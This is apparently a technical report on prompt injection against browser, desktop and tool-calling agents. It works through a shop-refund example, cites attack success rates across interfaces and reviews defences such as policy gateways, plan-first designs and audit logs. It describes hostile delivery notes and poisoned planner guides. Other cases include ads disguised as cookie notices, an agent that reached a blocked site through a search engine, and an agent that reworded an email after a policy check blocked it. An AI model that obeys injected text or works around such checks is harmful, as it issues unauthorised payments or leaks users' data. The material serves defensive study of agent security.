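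The user's task greatly affected how often the model attempted an attack. On the email site, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 97% of the attacks when the user had asked it to reply to emails, and 17% when the user had asked only for a summary. Cao and colleagues suggest that an instruction is more convincing when it resembles the work the agent is already doing. If so, a delivery note that mentions a refund would be more convincing to an agent that has opened the order to issue one.

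The timing of the hostile message had a less consistent effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable to messages that appeared late in the task and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to those that appeared early, but the rates were high for both.

The newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was also worse at recognising attacks in the computer-use harness. On Booking.com, it identified the text as an attack and ignored it in 17% of cases, compared with 64% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the email site, both models did so in fewer than 16% of cases. Both are old models as of late 2026, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

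### Tool results and trusted guidance

In the Android study, the planner's guide is the closest equivalent to a tool description. Someone other than the user writes it, the user doesn't normally see it, and the planner reads it as instructions for the job. The attack through the guide succeeded in all 20 trials, ten with each model. Screenshots could not reveal the attack because it didn't pass through the screen or the accessibility tree.

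But an attacker can't reach this place as easily as a delivery note. The researchers altered a guide that MobileRun had already stored. An outsider would have to get access to that file or persuade someone to install a hostile guide. A tool description on an MCP server that the shop runs itself is similarly hard to reach. An attacker would have a much easier time if the shop found a server on the internet and connected it without reading its descriptions. The perfect success rate suggests that hostile text in such a trusted position is dangerous, though the experiment didn't test tool descriptions.

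Attacks in tool results have been measured better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with Claude Opus 4.6, reports results from Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark of tool use built with the security company Gray Swan. The attacks were instructions in outside data that expert attackers wrote against many models, and Gray Swan selected ones that worked on several. Over 19 scenarios, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed was 21.7% when Opus 4.6 used extended thinking, in which it reasons at length before acting, and 14.8% when it didn't.

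Later Claude models resisted nearly every attack in that benchmark, so Anthropic stopped using it. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 instead uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and control of a graphical interface. The attacks are designed to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment.

| Model | Chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds |
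|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have included some, which should, if anything, favour those companies. But these scores combine all the interfaces, so they can't show whether tool results are safer than screens.

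### One model in several settings

Anthropic reports separate results for coding, graphical environments and browsers. Coding is the closest of the three to tool calls, because a coding agent mostly reads files and the output of commands. These are the results for Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. "Repeated attempts" means the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

| Setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts | One attempt, with safeguards | Repeated attempts, with safeguards |
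|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0% | 0% (200 attempts) | 0% | 0% |
| Graphical environment | 17.8% | 78.6% (200 attempts) | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Browser | 0.3% | 2.1% (10 attempts) | not reported | not reported |

In the browser, Anthropic tested safeguards only with extended thinking turned off. The safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 0.49% to 0.08% for one attempt and from 2.8% to 0.8% for ten.

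The first two rows differ in the attack as well as the interface, although VentureBeat described the contrast as the result of moving "that same attack" to a graphical system. Gray Swan supplied a stronger attack for graphical environments, which produced the 78.6%, because the previous attack's success rate there had already fallen to 0% against the predecessor of Opus 4.6. The previous attack also had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking in the graphical environment, the same as in coding.

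The two settings may still differ in safety. A test in which every attack fails can't show a difference, and the previous graphical attack succeeded in 7% of scenarios without extended thinking. But the gap between 0% and 78.6% doesn't measure how much risk screenshots add.

The results for Opus 5 look quite different. Each cell gives the share of all attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the models used extended thinking.

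| Model | Coding | Graphical environment | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
| with safeguards | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |
| with safeguards | 0.09% (5 of 40) | 1.46% (4 of 14) | 0% (0 of 129) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |
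| with safeguards | 0.41% (11 of 40) | 0.46% (3 of 14) | 0% (0 of 129) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |
| with safeguards | 0.18% (4 of 40) | 0.25% (1 of 14) | 0% (0 of 129) |

The most vulnerable interface varies by model, which suggests that no interface is inherently more dangerous by a wide margin. Opus 4.6 was by far the most vulnerable in the graphical environment and nearly safe in the browser. Opus 5 is most vulnerable in the browser, and attacks on it succeed at almost the same rate per attempt in the graphical environment and in coding. Mythos 5 resists almost everything in those two settings but fails nearly a third of the time in the browser, while Sonnet 5 does better in the browser than in the graphical environment.

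Even for a single model, which interface is most vulnerable depends on how successful attacks are counted. Individual attempts against Opus 5 succeeded at the highest rate in the browser, but coding had the largest share of scenarios in which an attacker eventually succeeded, nearly a third when the attacker had 200 attempts.

The two measures can diverge because successes cluster. If every attempt succeeded independently with the same probability $a$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

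$$1-(1-a)^k.$$

With $a = 0.0054$ and $k = 200$, this gives 66%, so about nine of the 14 graphical scenarios should have failed, but only one did. Nearly all the risk for Opus 5 was in that scenario, where roughly 15 of 200 attempts worked, and an average over scenarios hides this. The shop's risk therefore depends mainly on whether its refund page resembles that scenario or the other 13.

Small differences between the rows also mean little. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 11 coding scenarios with safeguards and 8 without them. The safeguards are unlikely to have caused the increase, because the share of attempts that succeeded was slightly lower with them.

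### Why the tests differ along with the interface

In the July card, Anthropic used a different test for each setting:

| | Coding | Graphical environment | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 40 | 14 | 129 |
| Attempts per scenario | 200 | 200 | 10 |
| Attacker | Automated, developed against earlier models | Automated, developed directly on the test cases | Professional attackers |
| Safeguards added | Checks on incoming tool results | Additional checks designed for this setting | Checks on incoming results and on outgoing tool calls |

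Some of this is hard to avoid because hostile text appears in a file or a command's output in a coding task and on a page in a browser task, so the same scenario often doesn't exist in both. An attack developed for one setting may be pointless in another. Developers also strengthen a test when models start to pass it, which happens at different times in different settings. That is why the graphical environment got a tougher attacker in February.

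The tests also differ in how they handle attacks that the model might never see. In the February browser test, Anthropic counted only attacks that the model had viewed, because models take different paths through a site. The July test used only environments in which the model always encounters the attack. The graphical test for Opus 4.6 used simplified scenarios in which the hostile text was always discoverable. All three choices raise the success rate above what an attacker would get from text that the agent might never open.

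Real attackers usually have less information too. They don't know which model or harness the shop uses, and they can't test their attacks on its admin page. A customer could place several orders with different notes, but every failed attempt leaves a note in the shop's records, where somebody may find it.

The effect of extended thinking also depends on the setting. With extended thinking, the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 was lower in coding (7% of attempts, compared with 17% without it) but higher in the browser (32%, compared with 18%). A company that tested its agent in only one of these settings could make the wrong choice about extended thinking for the other.

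A fair comparison of interfaces would give one model the same refund task and put the same hostile delivery note in a tool result, an accessibility tree, the DOM and a screenshot. The attacker would also need the same chance to adapt to each interface. The Android study's comparison with and without screenshots comes closest, and it found no consistent effect.

### Newer models and pasted text

Resistance has continued to improve since July. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test the company reports.

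But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the model became worse at resisting hostile text that users paste into the conversation, even as it became better at resisting hostile text in web pages and tools. Pasted text bypasses all four interfaces. If an employee copies a customer's complaint into a refund request, any instruction in the complaint arrives as part of the employee's own message.

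## What an operator can restrict at each interface

No model resists every attack, and an agent can type $400 instead of $40 without any attacker's help. An operator can limit the harm in both cases by having software check each action before it runs. Suppose the shop's rule is that no refund above $50 goes out without a manager's approval. How hard the rule is to enforce depends on what the checking software receives:

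| The agent's action | What the software receives | What it still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| API or tool call | `create_refund`, order 1042, $40 | Nothing, for a single refund |
| Accessibility or DOM action | A press on element `r12` | Whether `r12` issues a refund, and what amount the form will send |
| Click at coordinates | A press at (1200, 600) | Which control is there, and then the same two facts |

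### Checking a tool call

Cedar is a language for access rules from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* happens to use a refund tool as its example. With amounts in whole dollars, the shop's policy would look roughly like this:

```
permit(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__create_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
) when { context.input.amount <= 50 };
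```

According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a gateway between the agent and its tools checks each tool call against the operator's policies. The check runs outside the agent's code, so the model can't skip it. The gateway denies any call that no policy permits, and a matching `forbid` policy overrides every `permit`.

Even a rule this short is easy to get slightly wrong. The requirement in AWS's example is to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but the sample policy tests for `amount < 500` and would deny a refund of exactly $500.

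The shop also wants larger refunds to go to a manager, but a plain denial only blocks them. *Progent* (2025) describes a similar rule language in which a rule can include a fallback for blocked calls. The shop's fallback could hold the call and show it to the manager. The harness should then run the exact call the manager approved, not a new one written by the model.

Zhu and Cai point out that individually permitted calls can add up to a forbidden result. For example, a limit on each refund doesn't stop an agent from issuing eight refunds of $50, for a total of $400. To prevent this, the software must check how much the shop has already refunded on the order, which isn't an argument of the call.

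### Checking a press or a click

The software can apply the rule to a press on `r12` only if it recognises the refund button, finds its amount field, and reads the value that the page will send. Vardanyan's browser agent does only the first. It reads the target's properties from the accessibility tree and blocks the click if they contain a word such as "refund", "delete" or "transfer", unless the user confirms. In the shop, this would interrupt the employee for a $40 refund as well as a $400 one. It would also miss a button labelled "Confirm", and a check on clicks alone would miss a form that the agent submits by pressing Enter.

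If the software also checks the amount, pages that keep their own copy of a field's value become a problem again. The software could read $40 from the field and approve a form that sends $400.

A click at coordinates gives the software even less information. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that allows clicks only at (246, 1023). Such a rule makes no sense, because the control at that point depends on the website, its state and the screen resolution. The harness can use the browser or operating system to find which element is under the pointer, then handle the click as it would a press on `r12`. A canvas may have no such element, so a model would have to identify the control from the picture, and the rule would depend on a guess. Typing 400 and clicking Refund are also separate actions, and neither alone breaks a rule on refund amounts, so the software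 has to connect them.

### Checking the web request

ceLLMate, a Chrome extension by Meng and colleagues, intercepts each request that a page sends to its server, so its checks don't depend on which button the agent pressed or how. It looks up the request in a list where the site's developers have described what each request does. It then allows the request, blocks it, or tests a condition before deciding.

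Their main example, which is similar to the refund rule, lets an agent check out on Amazon only if the total is under $50. The total appears only on the checkout page, which is gone before the browser sends the request to place the order, so the extension copies the total from the DOM in advance. If the agent changes a quantity and checks out immediately, the copy may be out of date, so Meng and colleagues slow the agent down between actions. They also add an optional counter, because an agent could otherwise get around the limit by buying two carts of $49 each.

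These checks added 7.25% to 15% to the time agents took. Writing and maintaining the lists is probably the larger burden. Meng and colleagues wrote one by hand for 51 GitLab operations, and any operation missing from a site's list is unprotected. ceLLMate also assumes that the agent can't use developer tools, which seems to rule out harnesses that give the model raw CDP commands.

The shop has a simpler option because it runs the server. It can have the server hold refunds above $50 for approval, and the limit then applies whether the request came from a tool call, a script or a click. The agent needs its own account, because if it uses the employee's login, the server can't tell them apart and the limit will apply to the employee too.

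### What the agent's login allows

An operator can limit a credential to a single operation. If the agent holds only a token for `create_refund`, an attacker who hijacks it can issue bad refunds but can't read the employee's email. A debugging connection to the employee's everyday browser profile gives access to every site where the employee is logged in. A logged-in desktop session also exposes local files, chat programs and anything else that is open.

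Removing one of the agent's tools does little to limit what it can do in such a session. Meng and colleagues describe an attack on OpenAI's Operator in which an attacker used text in a public GitHub issue to instruct the agent to find the user's private email address on the website Hacker News and send it back. When they blocked direct navigation to Hacker News in a different agent, Browser Use, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. Logging out of Hacker News would have protected the address.

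Companies can also apply their existing access rules to agents. According to *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), Chrome Enterprise, Google's browser for companies, extends an employee's access limits to the agent. The agent then can't export data that the employee isn't allowed to export. But if the employee may refund any amount, so may the agent, which is another reason to give the agent its own account.

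Vardanyan recommends splitting the work among specialised agents. In the shop, one agent could read customers' complaints without being able to click or type, and another could issue refunds without seeing the complaints. An attacker could still influence the order number and amount that the first agent passes on.

### When a call is more dangerous than a click

All this favours tool calls, but only if the tools are narrow. The survey *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an API call, shell command or piece of code can do the work of many clicks, so each mistake can do more harm. A `refund_orders` tool that accepts a list could wrongly refund a thousand customers in one call, while an agent using the refund form would have to repeat the mistake a thousand times, and somebody might notice. However, one click on the wrong confirmation button can be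 just as destructive.

A well-formed call can also be unrelated to the task. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is only supposed to read comments on a code repository, but a hostile comment leads it to call `delete_repo`. The arguments are valid and the agent's credential allows the call. Only a narrower credential or a rule tied to the task would stop it.

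Code execution removes most of the advantage of typed arguments. `run_shell` takes one text argument, and its schema doesn't limit what the command does. A filter that searches the text for "refund" can miss a script that assembles the word from pieces or runs a file the agent saved earlier. If the shop keeps the refund credential inside the gateway, where the agent's code can't read it, the code can request a refund only through `create_refund`, where the $50 check still applies.

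Controls on hybrid agents have a similar gap. Zhu and Cai argue that the same policy should cover structured calls and screen actions, because otherwise an agent can use the screen to get around the controls. An agent like UFO2, which turns to the screen when an API call fails, might treat the gateway's denial as a failure and issue the $400 refund through the form.

### Restricting sites and isolating machines

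Operators can restrict an agent to certain sites without knowing what each button on those sites does. Vardanyan suggests allowing network access only to the sites a job requires, so that an agent misled by hostile text can't reach an attacker's server.

For each task, Chrome uses two lists of origins (roughly, website addresses), according to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). The agent can only read origins on one list, but can also click and type on origins on the other. A component that never receives untrusted page content decides which origins belong on the lists. If an advertisement comes from an unlisted origin, the model doesn't receive it. The first version of this system tracked only the origins where the agent can act, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected users' tasks.

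Chrome also has a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that approves or vetoes each action. It receives only metadata about the action, so hostile text on a page can't reach it directly. Parker doesn't say whether the metadata would include the amount of a refund.

Some of Chrome's checks are fixed rules, such as a list of banking and medical sites that always require confirmation, and others depend on a model's judgement. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase or payment, while Berschadski, eight months later, writes that Chrome requires human approval for high-stakes actions. Neither reports how many tasks fail because of the checks, how much delay they add, or how often the agent fails to pause.

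Site restrictions can't protect the shop from content on its own pages, because the delivery note and the Refund button share an origin. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets permissions for each element. For every button, a model decides whether the user's task requires it, and the software rejects any click that lacks permission. The model sees only the task and the chain of DOM elements that contain the button, so a hostile review elsewhere on the page can't influence its decision. Because text inside the chain might, the software also looks for headings and labels that mark user content before it shows that content to the model.

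Without attacks, Prismata lowered task success on WebArena from 29.9% to 26.6%. On a matched set of 20 tasks, it raised model costs by 47%, even with caching. Total model request time rose about 2.5-fold, though some requests ran in parallel. Prismata handles text, not screenshots, and depends on the agent being unable to run its own scripts. It also wouldn't enforce the $50 rule, because a refund task requires the Refund button whatever the amount.

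Running the agent on an isolated machine limits what else it can reach. The shop could use a virtual machine that has no personal files and is logged in only to the admin page. Isolation works especially well for coding agents, which, as Zhu and Cai note, can test their changes in a sandbox and hand them over for review. But a refund takes effect on the shop's server, outside the virtual machine, so deleting the machine doesn't reverse it.

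### Fixing the plan before reading the page

A filter can scan pages for attacks before the model reads them. Anthropic reports that improved safeguards of this kind cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in its Chrome extension from 8.0% to 1.4%, but adds that no browser agent is immune. Plan-first designs instead try to rule out a whole class of attacks by having a model write the plan before it receives any untrusted text, so the text can't add a step.

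*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied this to desktop agents. A planning model writes a complete program without seeing the screen. As the program runs, a second model looks at the screen and supplies information the program needs, such as where a button is or whether a notice is open. This information can determine which branch of the program runs, but the second model can't change the program itself.

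Planning this way is much harder for a screen than for typed tools. On OSWorld, the plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, because the planner had to prepare for screens it couldn't see. Plans for AgentDojo, a benchmark with typed tools, averaged about five calls and four branches.

Foerster and colleagues report that the design kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when allowed five attempts per task. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence, the defended agent completed 62 in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 on the first. The first-attempt result is the one that matters for a task such as issuing a refund. The defended agent also used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended one.

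Piet and colleagues argue that websites should provide complete typed APIs so that agents can plan with named operations instead of clicks. They read WebArena's tasks and judged that, with such APIs, a fixed program could complete 81% of them without using a model while it runs. They did not run an agent to test this, and most websites have no such API.

### Comparing the tree with the screenshot

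A fixed plan still depends on the second model's description of the screen. Many plans include a step to close a cookie notice, so Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as one, and the agent clicked it. They call this branch steering, because the attacker makes the agent take a branch that the plan already contains.

Foerster and colleagues tried two kinds of cross-check. One compared the second model's answer with the DOM. It caught the fake notice when the DOM placed it in a frame marked "Advertisement", but not when the attacker used a type of banner that replaced this frame with a cookie frame. The other had an independent model check the answer against the screenshot and the original instruction. Small changes to an advertisement's pixels got past this check, even when it was strict enough to raise many false alarms. With the independent model added, the system used 6.57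 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

A check that stopped the agent whenever the accessibility tree differed from the visible page would often stop it over harmless differences. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) notes that the tree omits visible content if the page's developers marked it as hidden from assistive technology, and that the tree can contain placeholders for dialogs that aren't there.

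### Planning one action at a time

In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) showed that plan-first agents can also click the wrong thing. They placed hostile content on a forum page where such an agent was supposed to upvote a post. In four of five runs, it downvoted a different post, although its plan hadn't changed.

Their own system writes a new plan for each action and hides untrusted text from the models that choose the action and its target. For the refund, it would work like this:

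1. The software covers the delivery note and other untrusted parts of the page with labelled placeholders.
2. A model that receives only the covered page writes a short program for the next action. The program sets out any questions about the covered text and how it may use the answers.
3. An isolated model reads the covered text and answers. The program can calculate with numbers and branch on yes-or-no answers, but it can only pass free text along, for example to be typed into a field.
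4. The program produces one action, such as typing 40 into the amount field.
5. Another model locates the field on the covered page. The software looks up which element is at those coordinates and checks that the agent may type there.
6. The software carries out the action, and the process starts again with the new page.

Choudhary and colleagues tested this on 400 WebArena tasks with three models, running each task five times. The system completed 53.55% of tasks on average, compared with 55.12% for an undefended agent and 13.17% for one that planned the whole task in advance. The gap between the system and the undefended agent varied widely by model and site. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the system did 20.4 points better on the shop's admin site, but with Claude Opus 5 it did as much as 13.4 points worse on one site.

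The system used 10.3% more tokens than the undefended agent and took about three times as long. On the admin site, the average time per task with GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 106 to 402 seconds.

These tests contained no attacks. The argument for the system's security is a proof that assumes, among other things, that the software covers everything an attacker could have written. Choudhary and colleagues wrote the covering rules by hand for each site's DOM. Desktop programs have no DOM, so *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* labels trusted content from the accessibility tree instead, where a single capture can reach 200,000 tokens.

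The proof also doesn't show that a permitted value is correct. If the program takes the refund amount from the customer's complaint, the customer can write $400, and the agent will type it into the right field. The shop would still need the $50 rule to stop the payment.

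## What the log of each interface shows

Two weeks after the agent refunds order 1042, the shop's accountant wants to know how much money went out, for which order, and who allowed it. The accountant has to get these answers from the log, and the agent's interface affects how many of them are recorded there.

### Four entries for one refund

The step that sends the money could appear in the log in any of these forms. The text after each arrow is the result that came back:

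```
create_refund(order_id=1042, amount=40.00)             → ok, refund_id R-881
press r12, button "Refund"                             → invoked
document.querySelector('#order-1042 .refund').click()  → no value
left_click [910, 455]                                  → OK
```

To reconstruct the refund, the accountant needs the target (the kind of operation and the order), the value, the effect and the authority for it. The table gives what a reader can recover from each entry alone:

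| Entry | Operation | Order | Amount | Effect | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Refund | 1042 | $40 | Refund R-881 issued | No |
| Press on a named button | Refund, from the button's name | No | No | No | No |
| Selector | Refund, from the class name | 1042, from the element's ID | No | No | No |
| Click at coordinates | No | No | No | No | No |

The entry for the click doesn't identify what was clicked. The press on `r12` could belong to any order with a Refund button, and "invoked" confirms only that the operating system pressed it. The accountant can learn more from the selector, but only by trusting that the page's developers put order numbers in element IDs and that a control with the class `refund` issues refunds rather than just opening a form.

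A complete log also contains the agent's observations, which can fill some gaps. If the harness kept the accessibility tree that the agent read before pressing `r12`, the heading "Refund order 1042" identifies the order, and the Amount field shows the $40. Without the observations, the record of that press is nearly useless.

None of the four entries records who authorized the action. The employee's request is usually at the start of the run, and a manager's approval may be in another system.

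### Action coverage and record fidelity

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define two measures that separate missing entries from thin ones. The action coverage rate (ACR) is the share of relevant actions that left any trace in the log:

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{\text{relevant actions with at least one recoverable field}}{\text{all relevant actions}}.$$

Record fidelity (RF) is the average share of required fields that a reader can recover, counting only the actions that the log covers. If $C$ is the set of covered actions, and action $i$ has $f_i$ required fields of which $r_i$ are recoverable, then

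$$\text{RF} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \frac{r_i}{f_i}.$$

If each of the four entries is a log of one relevant action, coverage is 1 out of 1, or 100%, for all of them. Across the five fields in the table, record fidelity is 80% for the tool call, 20% for the button press, 40% for the selector and 0% for the click. A log of four different refunds, one in each form, would also have 100% coverage but only 35% fidelity.

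Coverage falls when actions are missing from the log. On the refund form, typing the amount and pressing the button are both relevant, so a log that records the press but not the typing covers 50%.

The four fidelities depend on which fields are counted. Without the authority field, they would be 100%, 25%, 50% and 0%, in the same order as before. Nian and colleagues leave each organisation to decide which actions are relevant and what scores are good enough. They have not yet completely audited a deployed agent with these measures, so it's unclear how well ordinary logs would do.

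Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, did not log every administrative action that its documentation listed. After the researchers reported four unlogged actions, Copilot Studio still failed to log two of them consistently. These gaps involved administrators' changes rather than an agent's clicks, but they show that a product's documentation is weak evidence of what it logs.

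### When the log cannot settle the $50 rule

An auditor who checks a past refund against the shop's rule, which requires a manager's approval above $50, can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log doesn't contain enough information to decide. Nian and colleagues prove a short proposition about the last case. Let $F_\pi$ be the fields that rule $\pi$ needs, $S_\pi$ the steps whose records could help to decide it, and $\hat F(s)$ the fields that the log preserves about step $s$. The rule is decidable only if

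$$F_\pi \subseteq \bigcup_{s \in S_\pi} \hat F(s).$$

If every relevant record lacks a field that a rule depends on, a reviewer can't tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many other events the log contains. For example, a reviewer can't tell from a thousand entries like `left_click [910, 455]` whether a refund exceeded $50.

The field doesn't have to be in the entry for the click itself. Suppose the log also contains the two actions before it:

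```
left_click [905, 402]  → OK
type "40"              → OK
left_click [910, 455]  → OK
```

An auditor now has a number, but it may not be the amount refunded, because the agent may have typed it into the wrong field or into one that already contained an amount. To apply the rule, the auditor needs a screenshot taken just before the last click or, better, the shop's own record of the payment.

Taken literally, the proposition is a little too strict for this rule. The log of the tool call has an amount but no approval field, so the definition makes the rule undecidable even for a $40 refund. But a $40 refund needs no approval, so the auditor can conclude from the amount alone that the agent complied. The missing approval field matters only for amounts above $50. A more sensible definition would let the required fields depend on the amount.

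The converse of the proposition doesn't hold, because a log can contain an amount and an approval and still mislead the auditor if the manager approved a different refund. To check a rule on the total refunded per order, the auditor also needs the order number in every entry to add up the refunds on each order.

### Recording who authorised the action

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a record with eight parts for each action. Applied to a $400 refund, it would contain:

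- the call that the model proposed
- the rules that the software checked, their version and the verdict
- the manager who approved it, the time, and the wording of the approval request
- the call that actually ran
- the result
- the sources that the agent had read, and whether it was working on a live or a test system
- the versions of the agent and its tools
- any other agent that delegated the task, and the limits of that authority

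Logging the proposed call separately from the call that ran lets an auditor detect any change between the two. Bindschaedler and colleagues also want each approval to carry a cryptographic signature tied to the action, so that nobody can attach a manager's approval of one refund to a different refund.

The log should also include refused attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocked an agent's first email. The agent changed the text and tried again, and a person approved the second version. A log of only the queries and the sent email would not show whether the agent had worked around the policy. In the shop, a reviewer would interpret a successful $50 refund differently if the log showed that the gateway had denied a $400 refund a minute earlier.

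The software that checks a call before it runs is well placed to log most of this, since it already has the arguments and the verdict. Aegis, a tool from the same research group as *Auditable Agents*, does so for tool calls and adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each. It records which agent made the call, but not the whole chain of people and agents who delegated the work.

### What commercial harnesses store

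The click in the table is close to what real systems produce. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks for a picture of a cat, and Claude explains that it is opening the web browser, then clicks at `[512, 742]`. Without that explanation or a screenshot, the log entry would not show that the click had anything to do with a browser.

In the interface described in *Computer use*, Google's documentation for operating a computer with its Gemini models, a click contains `x`, `y` and an `intent` that explains it, such as "Click the search box to type the destination." The coordinates run from 0 to 1,000 whatever the size of the screen, so a log shows where the click landed only if it also records the screen size. For example, the point (450, 120) is pixel (648, 108) on the 1440 by 900 screen in Google's sample code, and (864, 129) on a 1920 by 1080 screen.

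One entry can also stand for several actions. When Google's sample harness receives a `type` action, it clicks on the field if the model supplied a position, selects the existing text, deletes it, types the new text and presses Enter if asked. The deletion doesn't appear in the model's action. In an amount field, it can change how much the agent refunds, so an auditor may need the harness version as well as the log. In the loop that OpenAI's *Computer use* describes, the harness captures the screen only after a whole batch of actions, so the screens in between go unrecorded unless the developer adds more screenshots.

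Copilot Studio's detailed log records the type, coordinates, time and screenshot of each action, and the user account involved, according to *Monitor computer use*, Microsoft's preview documentation for the feature. It also lists the websites and programs the agent opened, the credentials it used and the number of times it turned to a human. Reviewers can replay the screenshots step by step. Microsoft's *Computer-using agents now deliver more secure UI automation* recommends using the replay to find the step at which an interface changed, and exporting the log for audits.

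Copilot Studio keeps these detailed logs for seven days by default. If the shop's accountant asked after two weeks, the logs would be gone unless somebody had chosen a longer period.

### Making a coordinate log readable

A harness can add context to a click when it happens. The additions that help most are the element under the pointer, images from before and after the action, and the state of the windows. A fuller entry for the refund click might look like this:

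```json
{ "time": "2026-12-04T10:15:07Z",
  "action": "left_click", "point": [910, 455],
  "screenshot_size": [1456, 819], "screen_size": [1920, 1080],
  "window": "Shop admin - Order 1042",
  "element": { "role": "button", "name": "Refund", "match": "resolved" },
  "before": "img-8f3a", "after": "img-c27d" }
```

A reader can recover the operation from the element, the order from the window title, and the amount from the image taken before the click, which raises record fidelity from 0% to 60%. If the second image shows "Refund issued", and the page displays that message only after the server confirms the payment, the reader can also recover the effect. Fidelity then reaches 80%, the same as for the tool call, but the record still doesn't show the authority.

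Three recent systems store different parts of such an entry. *Work2Skill* (2026) describes a tool that records people's work on a computer, and an agent later writes instructions from the recording. The same method would work for recording an agent's clicks. One entry has the caption "Left Click push button - Calendar", which is far easier to read than a pair of coordinates.

On Linux, the recorder gets the name of a clicked element by querying the accessibility interface for the elements at that point. There are usually several, because a button sits inside a panel inside a window. The recorder gives priority to elements in the active window, then to named controls such as buttons, then to other named elements, and then to deeper and smaller ones. It marks the match as resolved, coarse, unresolved or failed. If a click has no match, the software can use one from the nearest specific accessibility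 event within three seconds.

That rule suits a person working at normal speed. An agent that sends a batch of clicks might press several buttons in three seconds, and the log could label one click with the name of another click's target. The paper describes its matching as heuristic and reports no error rate. The recorder stores the source of a borrowed name and the time difference, so an auditor can treat such entries with more suspicion.

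*EchoPath* relies on images instead of names. Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues (2026), in *EchoPath*, built it to replay tasks that an agent has already completed, which requires a precise record of each action. For every step, the software does the following:

1. It takes a screenshot.
2. It records the requested action and its source.
3. It carries out the action and waits briefly for the screen to settle.
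4. It takes another screenshot.
5. It stores the times, the output or error, the position of the mouse, and the sizes needed to convert between screenshot and screen coordinates.

If the action fails, EchoPath still tries to take the second screenshot and writes an entry marked as an error. For clicks, it also stores a small picture of the target and information about the window.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether these small pictures identify the target. For 200 recorded actions, their software searched the original screenshot for the stored picture. It accepted a match in 95.5% of cases, and every accepted match was exactly at the recorded point. Most of the rejections involved controls that looked alike. In a list of orders, the picture of one Refund button would match all the others, so an auditor would need the full screenshot to find the right row.

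Logs need not take up much storage. The records that Zhao and colleagues kept for replay took up roughly 0.2 megabytes plus 0.02 megabytes per step, or about 0.8 megabytes for a 30-step refund. EchoPath stores identical images only once. A log for auditors would be larger, because the replay records leave out the redundant steps that the agent took the first time.

Tactile also records why the agent chose its target. According to Liu and colleagues, its trace contains the observations, the selected candidate, the planned action, the result, and a summary of how the agent checked the result. The trace also notes when the evidence for success is weak.

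Tactile's log helps an auditor locate the error after a failed refund. The Refund button may have been missing from the observation, or Tactile may have filtered it out of the shortened list or ranked it too low. The agent may also have picked the right button but operated it the wrong way, or operated it correctly but never confirmed the result. A plain coordinate log would show each of these failures as a click followed by "OK".

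Indirect evidence suggests that control names, images and typed text each make a log more useful. In one *Work2Skill* experiment, GPT-5.5 wrote instructions from recordings of 64 tasks, then followed them to do the same tasks. It scored 85.3 out of 100 when it worked from the full recordings. Removing the images, the control names or the keyboard log lowered the score by 5.0 to 10.6 points. A text list of actions with named controls was also more useful than video alone. But the experiment measured how well a model could learn from the recordings, which is a different task from finding an error in them.

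### What a detailed log can still hide

A script can perform any number of operations in one entry:

```js
app.orders.late().forEach(o => o.settle({ amount: 40 }))
```

The entry contains the amount of each refund but doesn't list the orders, and the number of refunds depends on how many orders were late at that moment. An auditor could read the code correctly and still not know whether the agent sent $40 or $40,000. The shop can fix this by having its server log the order, the amount and the requesting account for each refund.

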